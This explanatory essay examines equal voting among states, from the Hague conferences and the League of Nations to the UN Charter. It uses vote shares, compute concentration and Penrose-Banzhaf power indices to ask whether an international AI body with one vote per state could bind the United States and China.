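# One State, One Vote: Sovereign Equality in International Organizations and in an AI Body

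## Equal votes between states and the question they raise for an AI body

In most international organizations, each member state gets one vote of equal weight, whether it has a billion inhabitants or ten thousand. This rule is called one state, one vote, or equal voting. Governments use it to decide on disease control, civil aviation and the budget of the United Nations (UN), and some of them now want international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI) as well. But companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If every state has one vote, can the states that build no frontier AI set rules for the two that build most of it?

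When each state has one vote, other states can easily outvote the United States and China. The two countries together cast about 1 per cent of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members. What either country would have to do after losing such a vote depends on rules that have little to do with how votes are counted.

Equal voting draws on sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing. This principle alone does not determine how an organization votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose members are also sovereign states, weight votes by economic size or shares of capital. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45 per cent of international organizations in the period after the Second World War used majority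 voting, 35 per cent used unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted voting. Majority voting and unanimity both give each state one vote, so roughly four in five organizations counted their members equally. These shares are approximate because the source is an informal research note, written in about twenty hours with much help from language models.

### How an assembly decides

An international organization's assembly includes every member state. Most organizations also have a council, a smaller organ in which selected members take decisions between or alongside the assembly's sessions. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, the Assembly votes on the budget and elects 36 states to the Council. A state can therefore have an equal vote in the assembly but no seat on the council, which does much of the work.

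Assemblies mostly decide by a simple majority, which requires more votes in favour than against, or by a two-thirds majority, which requires at least two votes in favour for each vote against. Both normally count only members "present and voting". The *Rules of Procedure* of the United Nations General Assembly define these as members that vote yes or no, so abstentions are not counted.

Suppose all 193 members attend a vote that requires a two-thirds majority, and 80 vote in favour, 40 vote against and 73 abstain. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal has exactly two-thirds of the 120 votes and passes with the support of 41 per cent of the membership. If ten of the abstaining states vote against it instead, the tally becomes 80 to 50, its share of the vote drops below 62 per cent, and it fails even though it has lost no supporters. Under a simple majority, it would still pass.

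A separate rule, the quorum, sets how many members must be present for a decision to be valid. The General Assembly can open a debate with a third of its members present, but it needs more than half of all members, currently 97, to decide anything. A state that attends but abstains counts toward the quorum, even though its abstention has no weight in the result.

Some decisions need a majority of all members, not only of those voting. A United Nations legal opinion, written when the organization had 150 members, deals with where the General Assembly may meet. If the Assembly decides in session, the ordinary majorities apply. If governments decide between sessions, an absolute majority of members must agree, which then meant 76 states. Under that rule, abstaining or staying silent has the same effect as voting no. Anyone designing an AI body would have to choose between these ways of counting,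 and the choice matters most for states that would rather not take sides between the United States and China.

Many bodies work by consensus, adopting a text without a vote if no member present formally objects. Consensus requires less agreement than strict unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through, but more than any majority vote, because one open objection blocks it.

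Three assemblies serve as the main cases for equal voting, and their rules are close to one another:

- In the General Assembly, under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote, "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and all other questions need a simple majority.
- In the World Health Assembly, the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the same arrangement holds under WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), with treaties and amendments to the Constitution among the matters that need two-thirds.
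- In the ICAO Assembly, under ICAO's *Standing Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (2008), each state with an accredited delegation has one vote and a majority of the votes cast decides, unless ICAO's founding convention requires more.

The General Assembly partly decides for itself which questions count as important. The Charter's list includes recommendations on international peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. AI is not on the list, so an ordinary resolution on AI needs only a simple majority unless its subject is peace and security. The Assembly can add new categories to the list by simple majority, which raises the threshold for later decisions in those categories.

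### What "an AI body" can mean

The term "AI body" covers institutions of very different ambition, and the most modest already belong to the UN. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, the General Assembly decided to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a June 2025 draft, places both among commitments concerning the non-military domain. As their names suggest, the Panel is meant to assess evidence and the Dialogue to let governments talk, and both can do their work without the power to command anyone. States' votes on AI in the General Assembly in 2026 are on record.

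The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a separate organization with its own treaty. China proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more governments, including those of Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization meant to promote cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development". These stated aims are broad enough to fit either a forum for technical assistance or a body that issues standards.

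Other AI agencies have only been proposed. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reviews the literature on them and cites Maas and Villalobos, who found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Their functions range from building scientific agreement and sharing the benefits of AI to enforcing standards or restrictions. Many of the proposals copy an existing organization, usually the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; or CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.

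The question about outvoting the United States and China matters most for an inspection agency that could limit the training of AI systems or send inspectors into data centres. An AI body modelled on an existing organization would also take on its voting rule, which is often not obvious from the proposal's name. According to Forethought's survey, the IPCC decides by unanimity, while the IAEA and CERN normally decide by majority. An "IPCC for AI" copied faithfully would therefore give the United States and China a veto each, while an "IAEA for AI" would not, at least in its general conference.

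What governments do now is far from these proposals. Natorski finds that companies and civil society take part in many AI forums, but that states keep the decisive role and the commitments they negotiate are soft law, which has no legal force. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that at the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, American representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese representatives presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good. By that account, neither government was asking for an agency with power over its own developers.

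### Who votes, how votes count and what the result obliges

Organizations decide separately who may vote, how the votes count, and what the result obliges anyone to do, but arguments about equal voting often conflate these questions. A hypothetical case helps to separate them. An AI agency has 150 members, including the United States and China, and its assembly votes 148 to 2 to cap the compute (processing capacity) that a developer may use to train a single system.

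**Who may vote** depends first on membership. A state outside WAICO has no vote there and is not bound by its decisions, so an AI body without the United States could give its members equal votes and still have no authority over half of the problem. Members can also lose their vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two full years has no vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A majority cannot expel the United States or China from the UN on its own, because Article 6 requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where both hold a veto. Companies have no vote in any of the three main assemblies. The firms that train frontier systems would have to rely on a government to speak for them, or attend as observers if the rules allow it.

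A voting rule sets both the weight of each vote and the share needed to win, and equal voting settles only the weight. In the imagined agency, equal votes with a two-thirds majority leave the two frontier states nearly powerless on paper, while equal votes with unanimity give each of them a veto. Weighted voting can also give a state a veto. Amendments at the IMF need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States is the only member with a large enough share to block them alone. Whether small states "control" a body because each has one vote therefore depends on the threshold too. Forethought's note describes the tradeoff between thresholds. Majority voting makes decisions easier to reach, but members can be outvoted, so states that expect to lose are harder to recruit. Unanimity makes joining safe because no member can be outvoted, but it slows decisions.

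**The legal effect of the result** matters most for the two states on the losing side. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the General Assembly usually addresses governments through recommendations, which members have no legal duty to carry out. A binding decision creates a legal duty even for members that voted against it. In an intermediate case, an assembly adopts the text of a treaty, which binds a state only after that state ratifies it, that is, formally consents to be bound by it.

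Even procedural changes can require ratification. In June 1954 the ICAO Assembly approved an amendment to its founding convention so that it could meet once every three years instead of annually. The *Protocol amending Articles 48(a), 49(e) and 61 of the Convention* (1954) required 42 ratifications for the change to take effect. ICAO also counts votes on such amendments differently. Under its 2008 rules, the necessary two-thirds is of all states represented at the Assembly and entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

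The WHO Constitution shows how far the legal result can vary while the voters and their votes stay the same. The World Health Assembly can act in at least four ways:

| Act of the World Health Assembly | Majority under the Constitution | Who has a legal duty to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (Article 23) | Simple | Nobody |
| Convention or agreement (Article 19) | Two-thirds | Members that accept it |
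| Regulation on certain subjects, such as quarantine or drug safety standards (Articles 21 and 22) | Simple | All members except those that reject it or enter reservations in time |
| Amendment to the Constitution (Article 73) | Two-thirds, followed by acceptance by two-thirds of the members | All members |

A member government has to act to stay out of a regulation or to join a convention, so one that does nothing is bound only by the regulation. Yet regulations are not on the Constitution's list of matters that need a two-thirds majority.

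If the imagined agency worked like the WHO, the effect of its 148 to 2 vote would depend on whether the cap on compute was a recommendation, a convention or a regulation. The United States and China could ignore a recommendation, though they would have to report each year on what they had done about it. A convention would bind those of the 148 that ratified it, but few of the 148 have any developer to restrain. If the United States and China had not accepted the convention within eighteen months, they would have to send their reasons to the Director-General. A regulation would apply to both countries unless they sent a letter of rejection within the notice period.

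Only the amendment procedure could legally bind the two states against their will, and it would do so once 100 of the 150 members had accepted an amendment. But both states would first have to join an organization whose founding treaty allowed this, and the other 148 cannot make them join by voting.

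## Sovereign equality and equal voting from The Hague to San Francisco

A state's freedom to stay out of an international organization comes from the doctrine that sovereign states are formally equal, which is older than any such organization. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace it to Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel, who wrote on the law of nations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Vattel, a Swiss jurist, gave the doctrine its best-known image in 1758, when he wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. He was not writing about votes in a world assembly, since none existed. Equal voting became a serious dispute at the diplomatic conferences held around 1900, where governments disagreed about how much the doctrine required.

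### Equality before the law without an equal vote

Vattel's dwarf and giant have the same legal standing. Either can own a house, and a court should punish either for burning down the other's. Similarly, a treaty between Luxembourg and the United States binds both, and each has a claim if the other breaks its terms. But equal legal standing does not determine how the two states should make decisions together.

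For a long time, states used the doctrine of equality mainly to keep other states out of their affairs. In *The Antelope* (1825), a case about a captured slave ship, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights" and concluded that no nation can impose a rule on another. The slave trade therefore stayed lawful under the law of nations for any country that had not given it up. *The Doctrine of the Equality of States and its Recent Modifications* (Weinschel, 1951) cites the judgment and Vattel as expressions of the same idea. In this form the doctrine protects even states that behave badly, and it gives no state a say in another's law.

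Later jurists distinguished between kinds of equality within the doctrine. Edwin Dickinson, an American lawyer whose 1920 book Weinschel cites, separated equality before the law from equal capacity for rights, and treated political capacity, such as a state's voice in international bodies, as a further problem. The United States shows that people can have legal protection without a political voice. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has promised every person, voter or not, the equal protection of the laws since 1868, yet many American women could not vote until 1920, and resident foreigners still cannot vote in national elections.

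Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued in 1944 that equality before the law rules out very little. A rule that grants privileges to any state that is a great power still applies to all states alike, since any state that meets the condition gets the privileges. Equality before the law would therefore allow great powers a permanent council seat or a heavier vote. Kelsen thought that when governments spoke of their equality, they really meant autonomy, the principle that no state has obligations to which it did not consent.

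Autonomy does not require equal votes either. An organization's voting rule is part of a treaty, and a state accepts the rule when it ratifies the treaty, as IMF members accept unequal votes. Sovereign equality gives each state the same right to refuse. But a government that needs a loan is less free to refuse than one that provides it, so states sometimes accept a smaller vote under pressure. That pressure is a good reason to criticize weighted voting, but it does not mean that the legal equality of states requires equal votes.

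### The Hague conferences and a court without judges

The two peace conferences at The Hague gave each delegation one vote. According to *International Justice*, 26 nations took part in 1899 and 44 in 1907. Most of the newcomers were Latin American states, which had good reason to care how votes were allocated.

*The Principle of Equality of States* (Karandashov and Shestakova, 2017) describes a "civilization test" by which international law before the Russian Revolution gave equal rights only to a limited group of states. Korea sent delegates to The Hague in 1907, but the conference refused to recognize them because Japan had taken control of Korea's foreign relations.

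The states that attended had equal votes, but a majority was often not enough. Under what Weinschel calls "quasi-unanimity", the conference did not need every delegation to agree, but it would not normally override substantial opposition. For example, Ruy Barbosa, the head of the Brazilian delegation, proposed that navies treat an enemy's private property at sea as armies had to treat such property on land. In the preface to *Discursos de Rui Barbosa em Haia* (2007), a collection of Barbosa's speeches at the conference, the diplomat Hildebrando Accioly records that 13 delegations voted in favour and 12 against. The proposal still failed because so many others abstained. In today's General Assembly, where abstentions do not count, an ordinary resolution with those numbers would pass.

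Barbosa's main fight was over a court. The 1899 conference had created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which despite its name was a list of possible arbitrators. Two governments in dispute picked a tribunal from the list, and the tribunal dissolved after giving its decision. This arrangement caused few disputes about equality because the list could be as long as its members liked.

In 1907 the United States, Germany and Britain proposed a standing court with permanent judges. Scott (1916), who had been an American delegate, explains in *The Status of the International Court of Justice* that permanent judges were attractive because they could build up a consistent body of decisions, and so develop international law as national courts develop national law. But a working court could not have a seat for each of the 44 states. Under the sponsors' plan the great powers would always have had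 a judge, while other states took turns.

According to Obregón, writing on the history of Latin American international law, Barbosa objected that the plan would turn the world's hierarchy into law and so violate equality. He also expected it to produce deadlocked decisions and an arms race. *Rui Barbosa*, published by FUNAG, the research foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry, says that the proposed composition rested on political and military power. A government that wanted a permanent judge would then have had a reason to buy battleships, which makes the fear of an arms race plausible. Barbosa put forward a Brazilian plan for every state to name a judge. He also spoke repeatedly on the composition of a separate International Prize Court, intended to hear appeals over ships and cargoes captured in war.

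His case was stronger than a general claim that equality requires equal votes, because courts are where states are supposed to be equal before the law. Choosing judges by their states' military rank could therefore damage the legal equality that even the great powers accepted. The sponsors could answer that a judge is not a delegate and should treat both parties alike whoever appointed him, but that answer would have been more convincing if they had been willing to leave their own seats to chance.

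The conference adopted a draft convention of 35 articles on the court's organization, jurisdiction and procedure, but it included no method for choosing the judges. Scott calls the result a "torso". The delegates recommended that governments bring the convention into force once they had agreed on a method. Scott was still confident of success in July 1914, a few weeks before the First World War began.

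Scott's appendix also contains a plan to get around the deadlock with a court "by and for" nine powers: Germany, the United States, Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia. Although the smaller states could block a universal court with unequal seats, they could not stop a group of powerful states from planning a court without them.

Brazilian accounts tend to treat 1907 as a victory of principle. Janssen (2024) uses diplomatic correspondence and the conference records to argue that the call for equality was a strategy in a contest over status. It let Barbosa lead a Latin American coalition, raised Brazil's standing in the region and even improved its relations with the United States, its main opponent over the court. Accioly's preface lends this reading some support. Brazil had coordinated with Washington before the conference, and Barbosa's first major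 speech backed the American position on private property at sea.

In 1926 Brazil left the League of Nations after the League gave Germany a permanent seat on its Council and refused one to Brazil. The episode suggests that a state's argument for equal votes may not be a fixed commitment. It does not prove that Barbosa was insincere, because a government can sincerely defend equality and still want a privilege when one is available.

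### The League of Nations and a veto for every member

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had an Assembly, in which every member had one vote, and a smaller Council. Under Article 5 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, decisions in either organ needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, unless the treaty provided otherwise. Procedural questions needed only a majority, and the Assembly could admit a new member by a two-thirds vote.

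League members had unequal access to seats on the Council. The Covenant gave five great powers permanent seats and had the Assembly select four other members. The United States never joined, so the Council began with four permanent and four elected members. The number of elected seats then rose in stages to eleven, and by 1939 only three great powers held permanent seats. The unanimity rule also applied in the Council, so an elected member could block a decision that Britain and France both wanted.

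Equal voting has opposite effects under unanimity and majority rule, and much of the later argument over the UN concerns this difference. When every member must agree, each state's vote is a veto, so the smallest state has the same protection as the largest. When a majority can bind the rest, any state can be outvoted. The risk is greatest for a powerful state, which has the same single vote as the others but far more ships, money or territory for them to make rules about. A small state also loses its veto under majority rule, but it can join a coalition to outvote a power that it could never coerce alone.

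The UN had 51 founding members. Under unanimity, any one of them could have blocked a decision. With every member voting, opponents needed 18 votes to block a proposal that required a two-thirds majority, and 26 to block one that required a simple majority.

Besson and Martí, in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, describe equal consent in its strongest form as a veto or a right of refusal. In most cases, they would replace it with equal participation, a right to take part in decisions but not to block them. They argue that vetoes keep organizations too weak to deal with war, pandemics or climate change, and that democratic legitimacy does not generally require them. Their argument that vetoes cause paralysis is persuasive, but a government that expects to be in the minority may prefer a paralysed organization to one that can impose decisions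 on it.

The League's founders relaxed the unanimity rule where it would have been absurd, but they gave extra weight to the Council's members. In certain disputes, a report by the Assembly had the same force as a unanimous Council report if all the Council's members and a majority of the other members agreed to it, not counting the parties to the dispute. A single Council member outside the dispute could therefore block the report, which an ordinary member could not do alone. The Council could also expel a member over that member's objection, and did so only once, in December 1939, when it expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland.

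The Covenant also protected members from being bound by amendments they rejected. The League could still adopt such an amendment, but a member that rejected it then had to leave.

The League period also brought a solution to the problem that had blocked the court proposed in 1907. Candidates for the new Permanent Court of International Justice needed absolute majorities in both the Assembly and the Council, which voted separately. Small states dominated the Assembly, and great powers had a stronger position in the Council. No government owned a seat by right, and a country with no judge of its nationality hearing its case could appoint one for that case. These equal rules still left room for an informal great-power seat, since a citizen of the United States always sat on the court even though the United States had joined neither the court nor the League.

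Weinschel reads the whole period as one in which great powers had probably always dominated international politics, but their dominance had no settled legal form until international organizations provided one. In the nineteenth century a great power got its way because it was strong, while in the League it also had a permanent seat. Barbosa's admirers credit him with the principle that guided both the League and the UN. This is fair for the assemblies, but the councils of both organizations gave great powers permanent seats, which he had worked hard to prevent on the court.

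### Dumbarton Oaks, Yalta and San Francisco

Weinschel notes that the phrase "sovereign equality" first appeared in a declaration by four great powers. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China issued it in Moscow on 30 October 1943, calling for a new general organization of states. The same four governments planned the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, in the late summer and autumn of 1944. They wanted a General Assembly of all members that could decide by majority, and a Security Council with permanent seats for the great powers, but they could not agree on how the Council should vote.

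Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Each Council member would have one vote, but a decision on anything other than procedure would need the agreement of all the permanent members. In return, a party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council was trying to settle it peacefully. The formula became Article 27 of the Charter. It originally required seven votes out of eleven, and now requires nine out of fifteen.

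Fifty governments met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the final text. Many of the smaller ones objected that the veto contradicted the equality stated in Article 2(1), and Australia led an unsuccessful attempt to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. The delegations had equal votes at the conference, but the Charter could not enter into force until all five permanent members had ratified it, so the smaller states could defeat the veto only by risking the organization. They had more success with the Assembly, which Article 10 allows to discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it, except while the Security Council is dealing with a dispute.

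The UN Charter gives every member an equal vote in the General Assembly and no member a veto, but most Assembly decisions are recommendations, with the budget as the main exception. Article 25 obliges all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but any of five states can veto one. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*, agree with the American lawyer Grenville Clark that the great powers accepted equal votes because they wanted a mainly advisory Assembly.

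Article 108, on amending the Charter, shows the trade most clearly. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members, followed by ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It then binds every member. With 193 members, 129 ratifications that include those five can change the legal obligations of the other 64 states. The old rule of unanimity therefore survived only for the five, although the San Francisco conference accepted that a member might withdraw if an amendment it opposed changed its rights and duties.

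At San Francisco, the drafters explained sovereign equality as a set of legal protections: states are equal in law, enjoy the rights of full sovereignty, are entitled to respect for their territory and independence, and must carry out their international duties. The list does not mention votes. The Assembly restated the principle in a 1970 declaration, and Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, ask why this was needed when the principle was already in the Charter. Under the declaration, states have equal rights and duties despite their economic, social and political differences, but it does not mention voting either. Article 27 therefore does not contradict Article 2(1) as a matter of law, but the smaller states' objection was political, and nobody really refuted it on political grounds.

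Some critics of the arrangement would give up equal votes in exchange for a more powerful Assembly. Weinschel argued in 1951 that a stronger organization with powers of decision should represent members according to population and economic and political importance, with some representation for every small state, and that this would make it possible to abolish the single-state veto. Nearly seventy years later, Lopez-Claros and colleagues made a similar proposal, with weights that combine population, economic size and an equal share for every member. Both proposals rest on the assumption that large states will not let an assembly bind them while their votes count the same as a microstate's.

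### Three seats for the Soviet Union

The rule of one vote for each state depends on who counts as a state, and in 1945 the great powers bargained over that too. At Dumbarton Oaks the Soviet Union had asked for separate membership for all sixteen of its constituent republics. At Yalta it settled for membership for the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics in addition to its own, and the United States and Britain agreed to support this. Both republics became founding members of the UN with a full vote in the General Assembly.

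A 1944 amendment to the Soviet constitution had given the republics the right to conduct their own foreign relations, but in practice Moscow decided their foreign policy. If Korea's lack of control over its foreign relations was a reason to turn away its delegates in 1907, the same reason applied equally to Ukraine's delegates in 1945.

The Soviet Union could point to other members that were not yet independent. India had belonged to the League and became a founding member of the UN while still under British rule, and the Philippines signed the Charter a year before it became independent of the United States. Stalin feared that Britain's dominions and America's Latin American allies would outvote him. Roosevelt obtained a promise of support for extra American votes in case he wanted them, but never used it. The Soviet Union's three votes out of 51 were far short of the 18 needed to block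 a two-thirds decision, so the extra seats mattered less than the veto. The two republics, Ukraine and Belarus, became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and still hold their seats.

Stalin was right about the votes. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the United States led a working majority in the early Assembly with its European and Latin American allies. The Soviet Union responded by using its Security Council veto about 80 times in the first ten years, mostly to keep out new members. The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970. By then decolonization had enlarged the Assembly, raising the number of African members from four in 1945 to 42 in 1969. The United States had once gathered majorities easily, but under the same voting rule it now faced a much larger and less predictable membership.

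Even while the United States had a majority in the General Assembly, it could not give the Assembly the Security Council's power to bind members. The "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950 allowed the Assembly to take up a threat to peace when a veto kept the Council from acting, but the Assembly could only recommend collective measures, including the use of armed force.

The General Assembly first took up a powerful new technology in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its first resolution created a commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and eliminating atomic weapons. Every member had an equal vote on the resolution, but only the members of the Security Council and Canada had seats on the commission, which reported to the Council.

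## How much power an equal vote gives

When the General Assembly voted on atomic energy in 1946, each of its 51 members had about 2 per cent of the votes. It now has 193 members, each with about half of 1 per cent. That is far more than the share of the world's people or wealth in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of fewer than 10,000 people, and far less than the share in the United States or China.

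### The smallest possible majority

If all 193 members vote yes or no, 97 votes make a simple majority and 129 make a two-thirds majority. Blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 votes, which leaves only 128 in favour. The United States and China together would need 63 other members to vote with them to block a proposal that requires two-thirds, and 95 others to defeat an ordinary resolution.

These numbers fall when members abstain or do not vote. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which divides the UN's regular budget among its members, passed by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions and 29 members not voting. With 162 votes counted, 108 in favour would have made a two-thirds majority, and 55 against would have prevented one.

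A majority of states can represent a very small part of the world. The table ranks the members separately on each measure and adds up the shares of the smallest 97 and the smallest 129. It uses UN population estimates for 2023, IMF estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) for 2026 (with older figures for a few countries the IMF leaves out), and the budget rates the UN General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027.

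| Share of the total (per cent) | 97 smallest members | 129 smallest members | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 50.3 | 66.8 | 1.0 |
| World population | 3.4 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| World GDP | 1.3 | 3.8 | 42.3 |
| UN regular budget | 0.5 | 1.7 | 42.0 |

The 97 least populous members have about 278 million people between them, slightly fewer than Indonesia. The 129 least populous have about 703 million, less than half the population of India. The 64 most populous members have about 91 per cent of the world's people but are one vote short of blocking a two-thirds decision.

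The 97 smallest members differ from row to row. Luxembourg is among the 97 least populous members but not among the 97 smallest economies. Bangladesh, with 171 million people, is among the 97 lowest payers because the Assembly caps the rate for the least developed countries at 0.01 per cent of the budget. Another 28 members pay the minimum of 0.001 per cent.

A coalition of only the smallest states is also unlikely. The 97 least populous members include Israel, Norway, Singapore and Eritrea, which have little in common apart from their small populations. The table gives the smallest population a majority can represent, and most real majorities include some large countries.

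### Who has the compute

AI is more concentrated than population or wealth. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The other 191 UN members and Taiwan share the remaining 18 per cent. The estimate, from October 2026, relies on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself.

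The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's earlier count of GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together, found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China 15 per cent as of May 2025. Smuggling makes such counts harder. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up roughly a third of the country's compute, with wide uncertainty. If customs records missed all of these chips, China's share would be nearer 15 per cent than 10. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* nevertheless judges that smuggling is unlikely to bring Chinese companies close to the largest American ones.

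Customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A ministry in Kenya can therefore use a model that runs in Virginia, but only if a foreign company is willing to serve it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

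Model development follows a similar pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19 of the American models, more than twice as many as South Korea, Canada, France and the United Kingdom together. Epoch AI's staff choose which models count as notable, so the list is not exhaustive, and "notable" is a wider category than frontier AI.

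Thirty-three countries host data centres able to train or run AI, and only 24 have the kind of compute needed to train advanced models, according to *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a report in the Croatian trade magazine Mreža on a University of Oxford analysis of cloud computing. At least 160 UN members therefore host no such centre. If they all voted together, they would have 31 more votes than a two-thirds majority requires. The 33 host countries together would have only about half the votes needed to block that majority.

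An AI body with equal votes could thus adopt rules for data centres without the support of any state that has one. A single company in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and Taiwan has no vote at the UN.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

A government's share of the votes does not show how often its vote will change a result. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose devised a way to measure this in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed the same idea independently in 1965. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) gives the standard definition. A member's Penrose-Banzhaf index is the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes by the other members in which that member's vote decides the outcome.

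In a committee of three members with equal votes, any two members can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order. Under a simple majority, the third member decides the outcome in the two cases where they disagree, so its index is one half. If the committee requires unanimity, the third member decides only when both others vote yes, and its index falls to a quarter.

For 193 members, the other 192 can vote in 2^192 ways. Under a simple majority, a member decides only when they split 96 to 96. The number of such splits is C(192, 96), the number of ways to choose 96 members out of 192, which gives

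C(192, 96) / 2^192 ≈ 0.0575.

A member therefore has about a 5.8 per cent chance of deciding the vote, or one in seventeen. The same calculation for the 51 founding members gives about 11 per cent. Each member's power has halved since 1946, while its share of the votes has fallen by almost three-quarters. Power has fallen less because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members.

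Under a two-thirds majority, a member decides when exactly 128 of the others vote yes:

C(192, 128) / 2^192 ≈ 0.00000116.

That is about one chance in a million. Taken literally, it would make a vote on an important question almost worthless, and governments would have little reason to care how anyone voted on the budget or on new members.

This figure is tiny because the calculation assumes that each government votes as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of the others. With 192 coins, the number of yes votes is usually within about 14 of 96 and almost never reaches 128. Under the same assumption, a proposal that needed two-thirds would pass less than twice in a million attempts. If the Assembly took a hundred such votes a year, one would pass about every 6,000 years. In the budget vote of December 2024, 157 of 162 votes were yes. The chance of that result with coin tosses would be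 less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

Sponsors negotiate a text before the vote and usually bring it forward when they expect it to pass, so yes votes tend to be more likely than no votes. If each member votes yes with a probability of two-thirds, still independently, its chance of deciding a two-thirds vote is about 6 per cent. That is slightly more than its chance under a simple majority when yes and no are equally likely. It is also some fifty thousand times its chance under the same two-thirds rule when yes and no are equally likely, a difference that comes entirely from the assumption about how governments behave.

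The index is still useful for comparing members under a given rule. It can show that a state's votes are worth less than they seem, as in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had no power under this rule, because its vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes for a decision, and their votes always added up to an even number.

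Nothing like this can happen when all members have equal votes, because each decides equally often whatever the threshold. To compare members, Petróczy uses a normalized version of the index, which divides each member's count by the total for all members. This gives every state in the General Assembly 1/193, under either a simple or a two-thirds majority. The normalized index shows that Tuvalu and the United States have equal voting power, but it does not measure how much power each has.

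### What happens when states vote in blocs

The assumption that states vote independently is even harder to defend than the assumption of a fair coin. States vote with their allies, neighbours and trading partners, and many agree on a common position before the vote. To see how much this matters, suppose that 41 of the 193 members form a bloc, decide among themselves by majority and then all vote the same way, while the other 152 still toss coins.

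Under a simple majority, the bloc decides the result more than 99 per cent of the time, because the margin among the other states is rarely larger than the bloc. Each member of the bloc has about a 12.5 per cent chance of swinging the bloc's internal decision, and so has more than twice the power it would have alone. The chance that a state outside the bloc decides the vote falls from 5.8 per cent to about one in 4,000. A member of the bloc therefore has about 500 times the power of an outsider, although each still has one vote.

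Under a two-thirds majority, the bloc's votes alone are seldom enough to carry a proposal. The bloc decides only about 3 per cent of the time, though that is still far more than one in a million. The United States and China would gain much less from voting together, since a bloc of two decides about 11.5 per cent of simple majority votes.

Research on the IMF points in the same direction, although the IMF weights its votes. Petróczy reviews several studies of IMF members acting in groups. Strand and Rapkin found that a united European bloc could rival or even surpass the United States, while Asian countries would struggle to do so without a wider coalition. Aleskerov and colleagues adjusted the index for members' likely partners, based on regional ties and economic integration. They found that the group led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States over decisions that need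 85 per cent of the votes, which the ordinary index does not show. In later work with trade data, they found that preferences for particular partners mattered more as the threshold rose, especially for smaller countries.

The General Assembly's history also supports the objection. The index treats each vote as a fair coin toss, so it gives the Soviet Union the same 11 per cent as every other founding member. But a majority in the early Assembly sided with the United States, so the Soviet vote would seldom have decided anything. Stalin, who worried about being outvoted, judged the Soviet position more accurately than the index does.

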